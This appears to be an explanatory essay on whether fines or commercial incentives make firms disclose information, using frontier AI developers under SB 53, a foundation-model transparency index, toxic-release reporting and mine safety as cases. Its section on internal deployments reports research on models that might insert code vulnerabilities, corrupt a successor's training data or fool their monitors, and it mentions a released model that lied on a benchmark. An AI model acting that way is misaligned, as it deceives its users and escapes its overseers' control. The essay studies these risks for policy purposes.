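# Using firms' commercial incentives to secure compliance with disclosure rules

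## What disclosure rules ask of firms, and when a firm complies

A disclosure rule is a legal or contractual duty on a firm to publish information or report it to an authority. Governments impose such rules when a firm has information that its customers, investors, workers or neighbours have reason to want but cannot easily get, such as what a factory emits, how a drug performed in a trial, or what a new AI model can do if misused. Disclosure can cost the firm money, so most rules carry a fine for non-compliance. Some also rely on commercial incentives, which are gains or losses in sales, capital, market access, legal exposure or reputation that depend on what the firm does. For example, a government can buy only from suppliers that let it inspect their security.

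Economists of regulation have long disagreed about whether rules work better when they rely on commercial incentives or on penalties. Since 2025 the question has also mattered in practice for the developers of the most capable AI systems, whose revenues are many thousands of times larger than the fines they face.

### Kinds of disclosure

Some disclosure rules require firms to publish information, which rivals can then see, and others require firms to report it to an authority in confidence. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) does both. According to the bill digest on the news site CalMatters, developers must publish certain safety documents, but they report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and those reports are exempt from the Public Records Act. Confidentiality spares the firm most of the commercial harm,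 but customers and investors can't react to information they don't see, so all the pressure on the firm has to come from the authority.

Timing also matters because it affects whether outsiders can notice a missing report. A periodic report is due on a known date, so anyone can see when it is missing. An incident report is due only after an event that only the firm may know about, in which case outsiders cannot tell a firm that had no incidents from one that didn't report them.

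A firm's willingness to disclose also depends on whether the news is good or bad for it. A company will often publish strong test results without any rule, because they help it sell. A rule matters most for the results a company would rather not show, and public disclosure of bad news about an incident is probably the hardest to get.

### What frontier AI developers know

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, uses "frontier" for developers whose systems match or exceed the most advanced models of the day and pose elevated risks if misused, stolen or compromised. California's SB 53 instead uses a fixed threshold, defining a frontier developer as a firm that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has over $500 million in yearly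 revenue. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are well above the revenue threshold.

These firms know a good deal before a model exists. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists the expected dates of the training run, the computing power it will use, the contents of the training data, the capabilities the developer expects, and whether it expects the model to approach a risk threshold. Biological sequences in the training data, for example, bear on whether the model could help with pathogens. The developer also knows where its computing clusters are, how it protects them, and how many weeks it has given outside testers.

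Belfield argues that writing this down costs little, because the firm already holds the information and the paperwork is a small fraction of the cost of a training run. Disclosing it, however, can harm the firm commercially. A rival can use dates and computing power to work out when a product will come out, how good it will be and what it cost to make. Details of the training data can reveal a source that competitors had not found, or supply evidence for a copyright suit. Belfield does not estimate any of these losses, and for several items he leaves open whether the public benefit outweighs the commercial harm. He suggests splitting some items, so that a developer could, for example, state publicly that its security is sufficient and give the exact level of protection only to its government.

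### A condition for compliance

In the standard economic model of enforcement, which Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, sets out in a survey of the field, a firm complies if and only if compliance costs it no more than the expected penalty, that is, the chance of an inspection multiplied by the fine. Disclosure needs a few more terms, since revealing a fact has commercial effects of its own. A firm that weighs only money will report when

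K + D − B < p(F + S)

On the left, K is the cost of preparing the report, D is the commercial loss from what it reveals, and B is the commercial gain from reporting. On the right, p is the chance that someone discovers the concealment, F is the fine, and S is everything else the firm loses on discovery, including lost trust, lawsuits, and the damage the hidden fact would have done if reported.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a report would cost a firm $1 million to prepare and $20 million in lost sales, and that nobody rewards the firm for reporting. If the firm doesn't report, it has a one-in-five chance of being found out, in which case it would pay a $1 million fine and lose another $50 million.

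| Case | Cost of reporting, K + D − B | Expected cost of concealing, p(F + S) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1 + 20 − 0 = 21 | 0.2 × (1 + 50) = 10.2 | Conceals |
| Fine of 10 | 21 | 0.2 × (10 + 50) = 12 | Conceals |
| Gain of 12 from reporting | 1 + 20 − 12 = 9 | 10.2 | Reports |
| Chance of discovery 0.5 | 21 | 0.5 × (1 + 50) = 25.5 | Reports |
| Confidential report, which cuts D to 5 | 1 + 5 − 0 = 6 | 10.2 | Reports |

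Multiplying the fine by ten doesn't change the firm's decision in this example because the fine is a small part of what the firm stands to lose. If only one figure changed, the firm would report once the fine exceeded 55, the gain from reporting exceeded 10.8, or the chance of discovery exceeded about 41%. The figures are invented, so they aren't evidence about real firms. A legislature willing to set a fine of 100 would also get the firm to report without market incentives.

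The condition assumes, for simplicity, that the firm is indifferent to risk and either reports truthfully or says nothing. Real firms can also publish a vague report, which may earn most of B while giving up little of D. If customers reward a report that they cannot check, the firm can earn B just by appearing candid, and it still needs some fear of discovery to report truthfully. The condition also assumes that the firm has the information, but a developer that fears the consequences of a bad test result can choose not to run the test.

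A firm's managers decide whether it complies, and they have incentives of their own. In *Profitable Misconduct*, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) show in a model that pay contracts often undermine enforcement, whether authorities target the corporation or its managers.

### How large the fine is

Under SB 53, F is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

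OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). That figure is a sales pace, not a year's actual revenue, but it is roughly in line with the $10 billion that an unnamed source gave for the third quarter in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that pace, OpenAI takes in $1 million, the maximum fine, about every ten and a half minutes. The maximum fine is 0.002% of its yearly revenue, so fines for 500 violations at the maximum would total 1%. For a developer that only just counts as large, with revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue, or about seventeen hours of sales.

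Profit would be a poor yardstick, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is profitable yet. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter and Anthropic one of $567 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Companies with such losses depend on investors, which can make B and S very large. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its public listing. If the discovery of a concealed incident reduced that valuation by 0.1%, the loss would be $1.4 billion, or 1,400 times the maximum fine. Whether investors would react that way is an empirical question, and they might not care.

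### Enlisting self-interest, or deterring concealment

Charles Schultze made the case for enlisting self-interest in *The Public Use of Private Interest*, published in 1977 while he chaired the US Council of Economic Advisers. He argued that a government intervening in a market can either add commands to private enterprise or change the information, institutions and incentives within which firms already operate. He thought American politics almost always produced commands, whether or not they suited the problem.

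Schultze objected to commands mainly because the regulator has to foresee everything. If it writes twenty-one pages on ladder safety, firms find the gaps and it has to write more. A tax on injuries makes every injury expensive, including those no official foresaw, and leaves the firm to find the cheapest way to prevent them. It also gives firms a reason to invent better methods, which he thought mattered more in the long run than getting the most out of existing ones.

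Disclosure fits this scheme less neatly than injuries do, because an injury tax is based on a number that outsiders can count, while only the firm holds the facts that a disclosure rule covers. A second difficulty, which Schultze concedes, is that even complete and neutral information may not help consumers much when a hazard is highly complicated, because judging it takes more skill and time than they have. He accepts that regulation, or even a ban, may be the better choice in such cases. The dangers of a frontier model seem to be this complicated, so B may depend on a small number of expert readers, such as large corporate customers, insurers and journalists.

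The deterrence position goes back to a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that essay, Becker (1974) assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. This account explains offending by differences in the costs and benefits people face, without assuming that offenders have a special psychology. The state can alter both the probability of conviction and the severity of punishment.

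Becker looked for the policy that would minimise society's total loss from offences, including the cost of catching and punishing offenders, rather than deter every offence. Catching offenders uses police and court resources, while a fine only transfers money. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the total loss is therefore smallest with a very small chance of a very large fine. However, Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally believe that certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In his model, this is true of offenders who like risk.

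A state can use the cheap version of Becker's policy only if it can set fines as high as it likes. Heyes gives several reasons why it often cannot: statutes cap fines, severe but rare penalties look capricious, and a firm cannot pay more than it owns. When fines are capped, the authority has to raise p, the chance of discovery. In the worked example, doubling the fine of 1 adds only 0.2 to the expected cost of concealment, while doubling p adds 10.2, because p multiplies the large S as well as the small F.

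Firms can act to lower p, though. Heyes describes models in which they spend money on making themselves hard to inspect, or on lawyers who argue for a smaller penalty. In one of these models, more frequent inspections can worsen a firm's environmental record because the firm responds by spending more on making itself hard to inspect. More thorough inspections reduce that spending.

Both men assume that a firm weighs costs and benefits, but they differ over which ones a government should try to change. Existing rules use both methods. Mitch and colleagues compared seven American security regimes, in industries from nuclear power to payment cards, and found that voluntary ones offered privileges such as eligibility for government contracts, while mandatory ones relied on penalties or on publicly naming firms that failed to comply. They could not say which approach produced the best security,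 because too little data on the firms' performance was public.

### The Harrington paradox

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington pointed to a puzzle in American pollution control. Firms complied most of the time, even though they risked little by breaking the rules. The Environmental Protection Agency usually did not pursue the violations it saw, and when it did, the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance. Heyes repeats the figures for Connecticut, where in an average year the state knew of 800 violations and imposed penalties in 21 cases. It collected an average of $221 in each, or less than $6 per known violation.

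Harrington's own explanation, enforcement leverage, is that an agency can treat firms according to their record. If the agency lets off violators that passed their last inspection and saves the maximum fine for those that failed, a firm with a bad record complies both to avoid the fine and to regain lenient treatment. The second motive can be stronger than the first.

Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory Dealing*, apply the same idea across rules instead of over time. If obeying each of two rules costs a firm 15 and the maximum fine for breaking either is 10, the firm will break both and pay 20 in fines. If the agency offers to overlook one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm pays 15 and obeys one rule instead of neither. An outside observer would see a firm complying even though nobody ever fined it.

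Self-reporting may also affect whether firms comply. In a model by Livernois and McKenna that Heyes summarises, a firm whose pollution equipment fails can either report the failure, and then have to repair it, or keep quiet. A heavy fine for the failure itself makes keeping quiet more attractive, so a lower fine can lead to more repairs and less pollution.

Other explanations don't assume that firms comply because of fines. Some managers report honestly as a matter of course. Heyes notes that researchers' equations for how much firms report typically still predict some reporting when all enforcement is set to zero. *Certainty of Punishment*, a paper on environmental enforcement, cites a substantial literature in which explicit monetary incentives crowd out the wish to obey the law, particularly when the sums are small. A token fine might therefore work less well than its size suggests. Employees,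 customers and investors may also punish a polluter more than the state does, which makes B or S large in the compliance condition. Of all the explanations, this one supports Schultze the most.

The puzzle may be smaller than it looks, because official statistics count a firm as compliant unless the agency has shown otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress, that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually complied. Another early study he cites found 65% of sources in violation, but only 11% of the time. Enforcement also has some effect even where fines are low. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, reviewed the empirical studies and concluded that monitoring and enforcement reduce both violations and emissions.

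Those findings concern pollution, which an inspector can often measure without the owner's help. An inspector cannot do the same with a test result stored on an AI developer's own servers, so a concealed result is probably less likely to be discovered than excess pollution. The compliance of Connecticut's factories is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would report test results if the fine for concealing them were small.

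## Safety reports that AI developers publish by choice

AI developers were publishing safety information before any American law required it. The usual document is a system card (some firms call it a model card), which is published with a model and describes the model's capabilities, test results and safeguards. When publication is voluntary, a firm faces no fine for staying silent, so F in the compliance condition is zero and only commercial gains and losses affect its decision. Economic theory predicts that these can be enough to make almost every firm disclose, including firms with bad news.

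### Why silence should unravel

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose that firms' product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that each firm knows its own score, and that buyers pay according to the quality they expect. If buyers assume that silent firms are average, they value them at 50, so every firm above 50 does better by publishing its score. The firms that are still silent then average 25. Once buyers realise this, firms between 25 and 50 also do better by publishing, and the average of the rest falls to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only firms below 1 silent after seven rounds.

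It depends on several conditions. Publishing has to be cheap. Buyers have to be able to verify what a firm publishes, since otherwise every firm would claim 100. They also have to know that a silent firm has the information, and they have to distrust its silence. Modest departures from these conditions leave many firms silent. If publishing costs a firm c points of value, and buyers rate silent firms b points too high, then all firms below a threshold t stay silent, where

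t − c = t/2 + b, so t = 2(b + c)

The left side is what a firm at the threshold gets by publishing, and the right side is what buyers think a firm that doesn't publish is worth.

| Change to the example | Firms that stay silent |
|---|---|
| None | Almost none |
| Buyers rate silent firms 10 points too high | Those below 20 |
| Publishing costs a firm 15 points | Those below 30 |
| Both of these | Those below 50 |
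| Half the firms have no test result, and buyers can't tell which | Those without a result, and those with a result below about 41 |

In the last row the untested firms are of average quality, so a firm with a poor result can hide among them.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested in a laboratory whether people are sceptical enough when information is withheld. In their game, a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked players about their beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so disclosure did not extend to the worst cases. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were correct. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least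 when they did not get repeated feedback.

A company that licenses an AI model gets little feedback of this kind, because it rarely learns the results of unpublished tests. But corporate buyers may well be more suspicious than participants in an experiment, so the record of what developers have published is better evidence than the experiment.

### Three editions of a transparency index

The longest systematic record covers developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Academic researchers began scoring these firms in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), partly to encourage them to disclose more. Each edition has 100 indicators, and a firm gets a point for each one it discloses enough about.

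| Edition | Firms scored | Where the information came from | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public documents that the researchers collected | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports that the firms prepared | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 firms, the researchers' own search for the other 6 | 41 | 95 |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of the index and was still the current one when the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on it in October 2026. It has 34 indicators on what goes into a model (data, labour, computing power), 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its distribution and use. Two researchers independently scored every firm on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The firms then saw their scores and could dispute them or publish more information, which raised the average score by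 almost 10 points.

According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), developers responded to the researchers' requests by releasing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This added 14.2 points to the average score, about two-thirds of the rise since 2023. Academics who asked for information and publicly ranked the developers obtained disclosures that customers and investors had not.

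The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers rewrote most of the test. Of the 100 indicators, 9 stayed the same, 36 were adapted from older ones and 55 were new. Many became stricter. A firm could once earn a point by saying that its model could do "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to get, such as asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them. The set of firms also changed. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) therefore advised caution in reading the decline.

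Some of the decline is probably real. In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers the researchers contacted submitted reports, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. A change in scoring can't explain that drop, although longer or more demanding questions might. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the six firms that appear in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. The 37-point loss by Mistral, a French firm, is weaker evidence because Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but left the researchers to search for its documents in 2025.

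Training data has stayed opaque through all three editions. In 2025 the average firm met 15% of the indicators on the properties of its data, such as size and languages, and 26% of those on computing power. Firms also disclosed little about how much people use their models, and for what. They did much better on usage policies and terms of release, at 69% each, which a firm needs anyway to sell a product and to defend itself in court.

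Transparency in this sense covers more than safety, and a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe or that the firm's statements are true. On the indicators closest to safety, Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 firms tested their model's capabilities before release and published the results with it, but only four did the same for risks: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also noted that developers of frontier models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI.

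### Late and thin reports

An annual index can miss a report that is published late or gives too little detail about a particular release. The Midas Project, an advocacy group, keeps a list of such cases. Gallagher describes several of them for the group in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Since the group looks for failures, its list doesn't show how common they are.

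On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. When the Midas Project asked for them, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that that model's evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since its release. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days without a report on it. The inference is plausible, but the evidence for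 it is circumstantial. Even on Google's account, the company had relevant safety results and gave only a one-line conclusion when asked about them.

OpenAI did publish a safety report, and the dispute concerns its content. The company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in the same month and classed it as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. In Gallagher's reading of OpenAI's framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. OpenAI says in the report's introduction that it is activating the associated safeguards, but concedes on page 29 that they may not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that the misalignment safeguards were meant only for models that can also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it says it has no robust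 way to evaluate. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the text was not ambiguous. Even a thin report was useful to critics, who could have this argument only because OpenAI had published both documents.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised along with other developers at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Its first draft, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came out in August, six months after xAI's own deadline. The new framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding.

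The two 2026 cases show that a firm can keep publishing safety documents while controlling when they appear, which model they cover and which of its own limits apply. Because California's SB 53 was already in force, the cases don't isolate the effect of market pressure.

### Which conditions fail

Preparing a disclosure takes little effort for firms of this size. Wan and colleagues gave developers four weeks, and up to two more on request, to answer on all 100 indicators. Some of the ten firms they contacted but did not score explained why they declined. One said its team was too busy, another that it did not regard itself as an AI developer, and a third that this kind of transparency did not suit a company selling to other businesses.

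The information a disclosure reveals can cost a firm far more. The copyright suits that Belfield mentions are a real danger, since Anthropic settled one of them, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. Firms may also keep their computing resources secret because they regard them as a competitive advantage. IBM nevertheless earned all 34 points for inputs and published the cost of its model, about $10 million. A model built on that budget probably has fewer secrets worth protecting than a frontier model. Consistent with this, the developers thought to use the most computing power disclose the least about it.

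The reports fall short more clearly on verification. Of the 12 firms that published capability results in 2025, only AI21 Labs and IBM supplied the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests. No firm adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, although a model trained on the answers will look more capable than it is. Only IBM published a risk evaluation that others could reproduce. A careful developer therefore has trouble proving that its good results are genuine, and if buyers discount everyone's claims, a firm that publishes nothing is at less of a disadvantage.

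Buyers often can't tell whether a silent firm has the information. Google's further evaluations of Deep Think came to light only because someone asked. When OpenAI says that it cannot robustly measure long-range autonomy, outsiders can't tell whether the scientific problem is hard or the firm would rather not run the test. As a sensible partial remedy, Wan and colleagues began in 2025 to award a point to firms that said they lacked certain information and named the party that held it, such as a cloud provider that knows how much energy a training run used.

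Business buyers seem more likely than consumers to distrust a developer that discloses little. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, which sell mainly to other businesses, scored 95, 72, 66 and 39 points in the 2025 index. Their average is more than double that of firms that serve both consumers and businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on a model takes on some of the model's risk, and so asks about data, tests and safeguards before it buys. This is the best evidence in the index that commercial incentives can produce disclosure. However, it comes from only four firms, and the three most open of them may have disclosed more because they had less to lose. The index cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

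The largest American developers behave as if a very low rank would hurt them but a high one would bring little benefit. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the 2025 table. If unravelling were happening, the best of them would have reason to publish more to stand apart, and the next best would have to follow. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the five coordinate their disclosures through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. They interpret the similar scores as a sign that all five want to avoid the bottom of the ranking.

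Some firms seem willing to accept even a last-place ranking. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety think tank, graded nine developers in six categories, one of which was information sharing. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not respond to its survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral came last and said the institute's framework did not suit its approach to developing models. Expert graders may well mark a firm down for silence, but neither ranking shows that customers left as a result.

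### Capabilities, risks and internal use

Unravelling also requires that buyers care about what the firm is hiding. They clearly care about capability, because a model that writes better code is worth more to the company that licenses it. A good capability result therefore brings sales, and a missing one looks suspicious. Much of the harm from a misused model, however, would fall on people who never bought it, such as the victims of a cyberattack, so buyers have less reason to pay for a low risk score. Wan and colleagues add that publishing a risk result could increase the developer's liability and invite lawsuits. In the compliance condition, a capability result usually has a large B, while a risk result has a small B and a potentially large D.

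Commercial incentives to disclose are weakest for models that a developer uses inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) examines models that do privileged tasks, which shape the developer's own research and systems, such as writing training code, generating training data and evaluating other models. A misaligned or compromised model doing this work could insert vulnerabilities into code or corrupt its successor's training data. Customers don't buy this internal work, so those who care only about the finished product have little reason to ask about it.

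Charnock and colleagues want developers to tell outsiders how long models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how much of the computing used to run models goes to internal ones. They also ask whether staff have tested a model's ability to fool the systems that monitor it.

So far, developers have mostly volunteered information that makes them look good. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Anthropic has said that its staff reported a fourfold average gain in productivity from its Mythos Preview model, and it published detailed test results for Mythos, including a large increase in cyber capabilities, before releasing it. A customer or investor can read all of this as evidence of a strong product, but none of it shows how much of the models'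 internal work a human checked.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge several reasons developers may have for withholding the rest. Figures on computing power could help rivals, as Belfield also warns, and a description of how models fit into the training process could reveal methods. Details of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade them. Regular testing of internal models also costs money, because the relevant benchmarks are difficult to run reliably.

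The cost objection is the weakest of these, since developers already report such benchmarks when they release a model. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report new results after each major internal update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Security is a better reason, but developers apply it selectively. Anthropic and Google have cited security as a reason for withholding other information, yet Wan and colleagues gave each the point for disclosing how it protects its models from theft. A general description of the protections was enough, and the researchers think it does little or no harm to security.

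To protect trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues recommend high-level public summaries, short delays, and fuller reports to regulators or to outside experts bound by confidentiality. This resembles Belfield's proposal to split sensitive items between the public and the government. It should work for most technical details, but the market can't respond to details withheld from the public. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues say the law does not specify what information about internal deployments developers should disclose.

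The remaining objection is that the facts themselves may look bad. A developer that admits to letting its models work for long periods with little human review may attract criticism or regulation, and Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries and confidentiality cannot fully remove this risk. They answer that a developer benefits from finding a worrying practice early, because it can fix the problem before an accident or an enforcement action. This gives the developer a good reason to look for such practices but a much weaker reason to disclose them, since it can fix them in private.

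## Disclosure that investors act on: toxic releases and mine safety

A government can require firms to publish unflattering facts about themselves and leave the punishment to the market. The best-studied rule of this kind created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public register of the chemicals that American factories release. Congress enacted it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law sets fines for failing to report releases but none for the releases themselves, so any reduction in pollution due to the register must have come through the people who read it.

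### Ranking factories by the pound

*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) reports that nobody tracked toxic emissions across the United States before 1987. Since then, a manufacturing plant with ten or more full-time employees has had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it makes or uses more than a threshold amount of a listed substance. The list had over 300 substances at first and over 600 by 1995. For each substance it must report, the plant states how many pounds it released into air, water and land or injected underground during the year, and how many it sent elsewhere.

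Because every plant reports on the same list of chemicals in the same unit, an outsider can add up the releases from a company's plants, compare the total with its rivals' and check a year later whether it has fallen. The comparison is crude, since a pound of one chemical may do far more harm than a pound of another, but a newspaper can use it to print a list of the worst polluters. Outsiders can't rank AI developers this way from their system cards, because developers choose many of their own tests and describe the results in their own terms.

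The EPA first published the national toxic release figures in June 1989. The Environmental Research Foundation's *RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News #135* (1989), a newsletter for campaigners, called the data on 19,278 manufacturers a "fabulous gift". In *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, Fung and O'Rourke (2000) attribute the register's success to campaigners like these. In their account, the government mainly supplies information, and citizens use it to put the most pressure on the worst performers. They call this "populist maximin regulation".

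### From newspaper to share price

Investors read the register too. To find out whether they react to it, economists calculate an abnormal return, which is the part of a share's movement on a given day that the movement of the whole market does not explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

They estimate a and b from the share's earlier returns. If a share usually moves exactly in step with the market (a = 0, b = 1) and falls 0.2% on a day when the market rises 0.5%, its abnormal return is −0.7%.

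Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied the June 1989 data release and found that print journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. Shareholders in the reporting firms had statistically significant negative abnormal returns, and the average firm lost $4.1 million in stock value that day. Share prices react to surprises, so the loss suggests that investors had underestimated the pollution or the cleanup costs and lawsuits that might follow.

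The $4.1 million is part of D, the term in the compliance condition for the commercial loss from what a report reveals. A company can reduce D next year by releasing less of its toxic chemicals or by reporting less than it releases. The share price thus gives managers a reason to do either, and their choice depends on what each costs and on the chance that someone discovers a false figure.

*Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the firms whose share prices fell most on the day their emissions figures were published later reported larger cuts in emissions than others in their industry. One would expect this if managers were responding to shareholders, but there could be another explanation. A company that had a bad year, or overestimated its releases in its first report, would probably report less later anyway.

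A single disclosure may matter less than comparisons from year to year. In *Toxics Release Information*, Khanna and colleagues (1998) studied repeated publication in the chemical industry and found significant negative returns once investors could benchmark a firm's performance over time. According to Bui's summary of their results, firms with negative returns then cut on-site releases but also sent more waste elsewhere. Sending waste elsewhere improves the plant's own figures, but someone still has to deal with it.

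Bui objects to the statistics behind most of these share-price findings. The EPA published every firm's figures on the same day, and share prices often move together for reasons that have nothing to do with pollution. If N firms have abnormal returns with the same variance σ², and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Treating the firms as independent means setting ρ to zero. With 100 firms and a correlation of only 0.1, the bracket equals 10.9, so the true standard error is 3.3 times the calculated one. A result that appeared to be three standard errors from zero is then less than one away. When Bui corrected for this correlation among petroleum companies, the negative returns were no longer significant.

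Her correction covers one industry, and later evidence from Germany conflicts with it. Massier and Römer (2012), in *On the Obligation to Provide Environmental Information in the 21st century*, used a regression method that allows for events affecting many firms at once and still found negative abnormal returns when the European emissions register came out. Investors probably react, but the size of the American reaction is uncertain.

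Investors may also be reacting mainly to the prospect of legal penalties. Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, an asset manager's summary of research by Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly, covers 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. The researchers compared share returns around the first press report with the fines, which they could document for 148 cases. Shareholders lost money when a violation was reported, but the losses corresponded to the legal penalties, with little sign of further loss from damaged reputation. If that holds generally, S in the compliance condition depends partly on F. Weak fines would then also weaken the market's reaction, so a government couldn't simply rely on investors instead of penalties.

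### Whether the factories became cleaner

Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and by more than half in 22 states. It is hard to say how much of this fall the register caused, because nobody has comparable figures from before it existed.

Bui tried to separate the causes by studying petroleum refineries, which have a stable technology and few ways to replace listed substances with unlisted ones. The refineries became substantially cleaner, but their toxic air releases closely followed their emissions of ordinary pollutants, such as sulphur and nitrogen oxides, which conventional regulation already limited. Spending to control those pollutants also reduced the toxic ones. Refineries also had lower toxic emissions for their size in states with specific goals for reducing toxics.

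Bui concludes that publicity contributed to the decline but that conventional regulation caused much of it. She thinks the register most probably had its effect through state and local governments, which used its data to regulate toxics more strictly. Customers had little reason to react, since petrol is the same product however much the refinery pollutes. An earlier study of Massachusetts by Bui and Mayer also found that reported releases had no significant effect on house prices, measured by postal district.

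The reported figures may also be wrong. The EPA gave no assurance of their quality until the 1996 reporting year, and its quality surveys covered only about 50 plants. Bui found reports in which a firm's reported total was smaller than the sum of its components. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with readings from EPA monitors. When reported emissions fell sharply, measured concentrations did not always fall by a similar amount.

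They also examined the first digits of the reported numbers. In many natural data sets, about 30% of figures begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not follow this pattern, which suggests that plants were misreporting them.

A plant could also report lower releases without lying. The law lets plants estimate releases, for example by multiplying the amount of a chemical they use by an assumed loss rate. A plant that uses a million pounds and assumes a loss of 2% reports 20,000 pounds. If its engineers adopt a new estimate of 1%, the reported figure falls by half even though actual releases haven't changed. *Phantom Reductions* (Poje and Horowitz, 1990), a report for the National Wildlife Federation, attributed many of the largest early decreases to changes in reporting rules, estimation methods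 and production volumes.

### Mine records that were already public

Mining provides a cleaner test of whether the audience matters, because the facts were public before the rule changed. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration already published each mine's citations and accidents on its website. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. That July, Congress included a mine-safety section in the Dodd-Frank financial reform act. It required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to repeat their safety records in those reports. Other owners, mostly private companies, did not have to.

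Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared the two groups of mines before and after the change. Citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% in mines whose owners had to repeat the records in their financial reports, relative to the other mines. Labour productivity in those mines fell by about 0.9%.

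The loss of productivity makes the results for injuries and citations more believable. Mine operators report injuries themselves and could have understated them, but underreporting alone would not have reduced output per hour worked. Citations are harder to manipulate because inspectors write them. Still, owners who file with the SEC tend to be larger and more visible, and may have reacted more strongly than other owners to the disaster and the stricter inspections that followed it.

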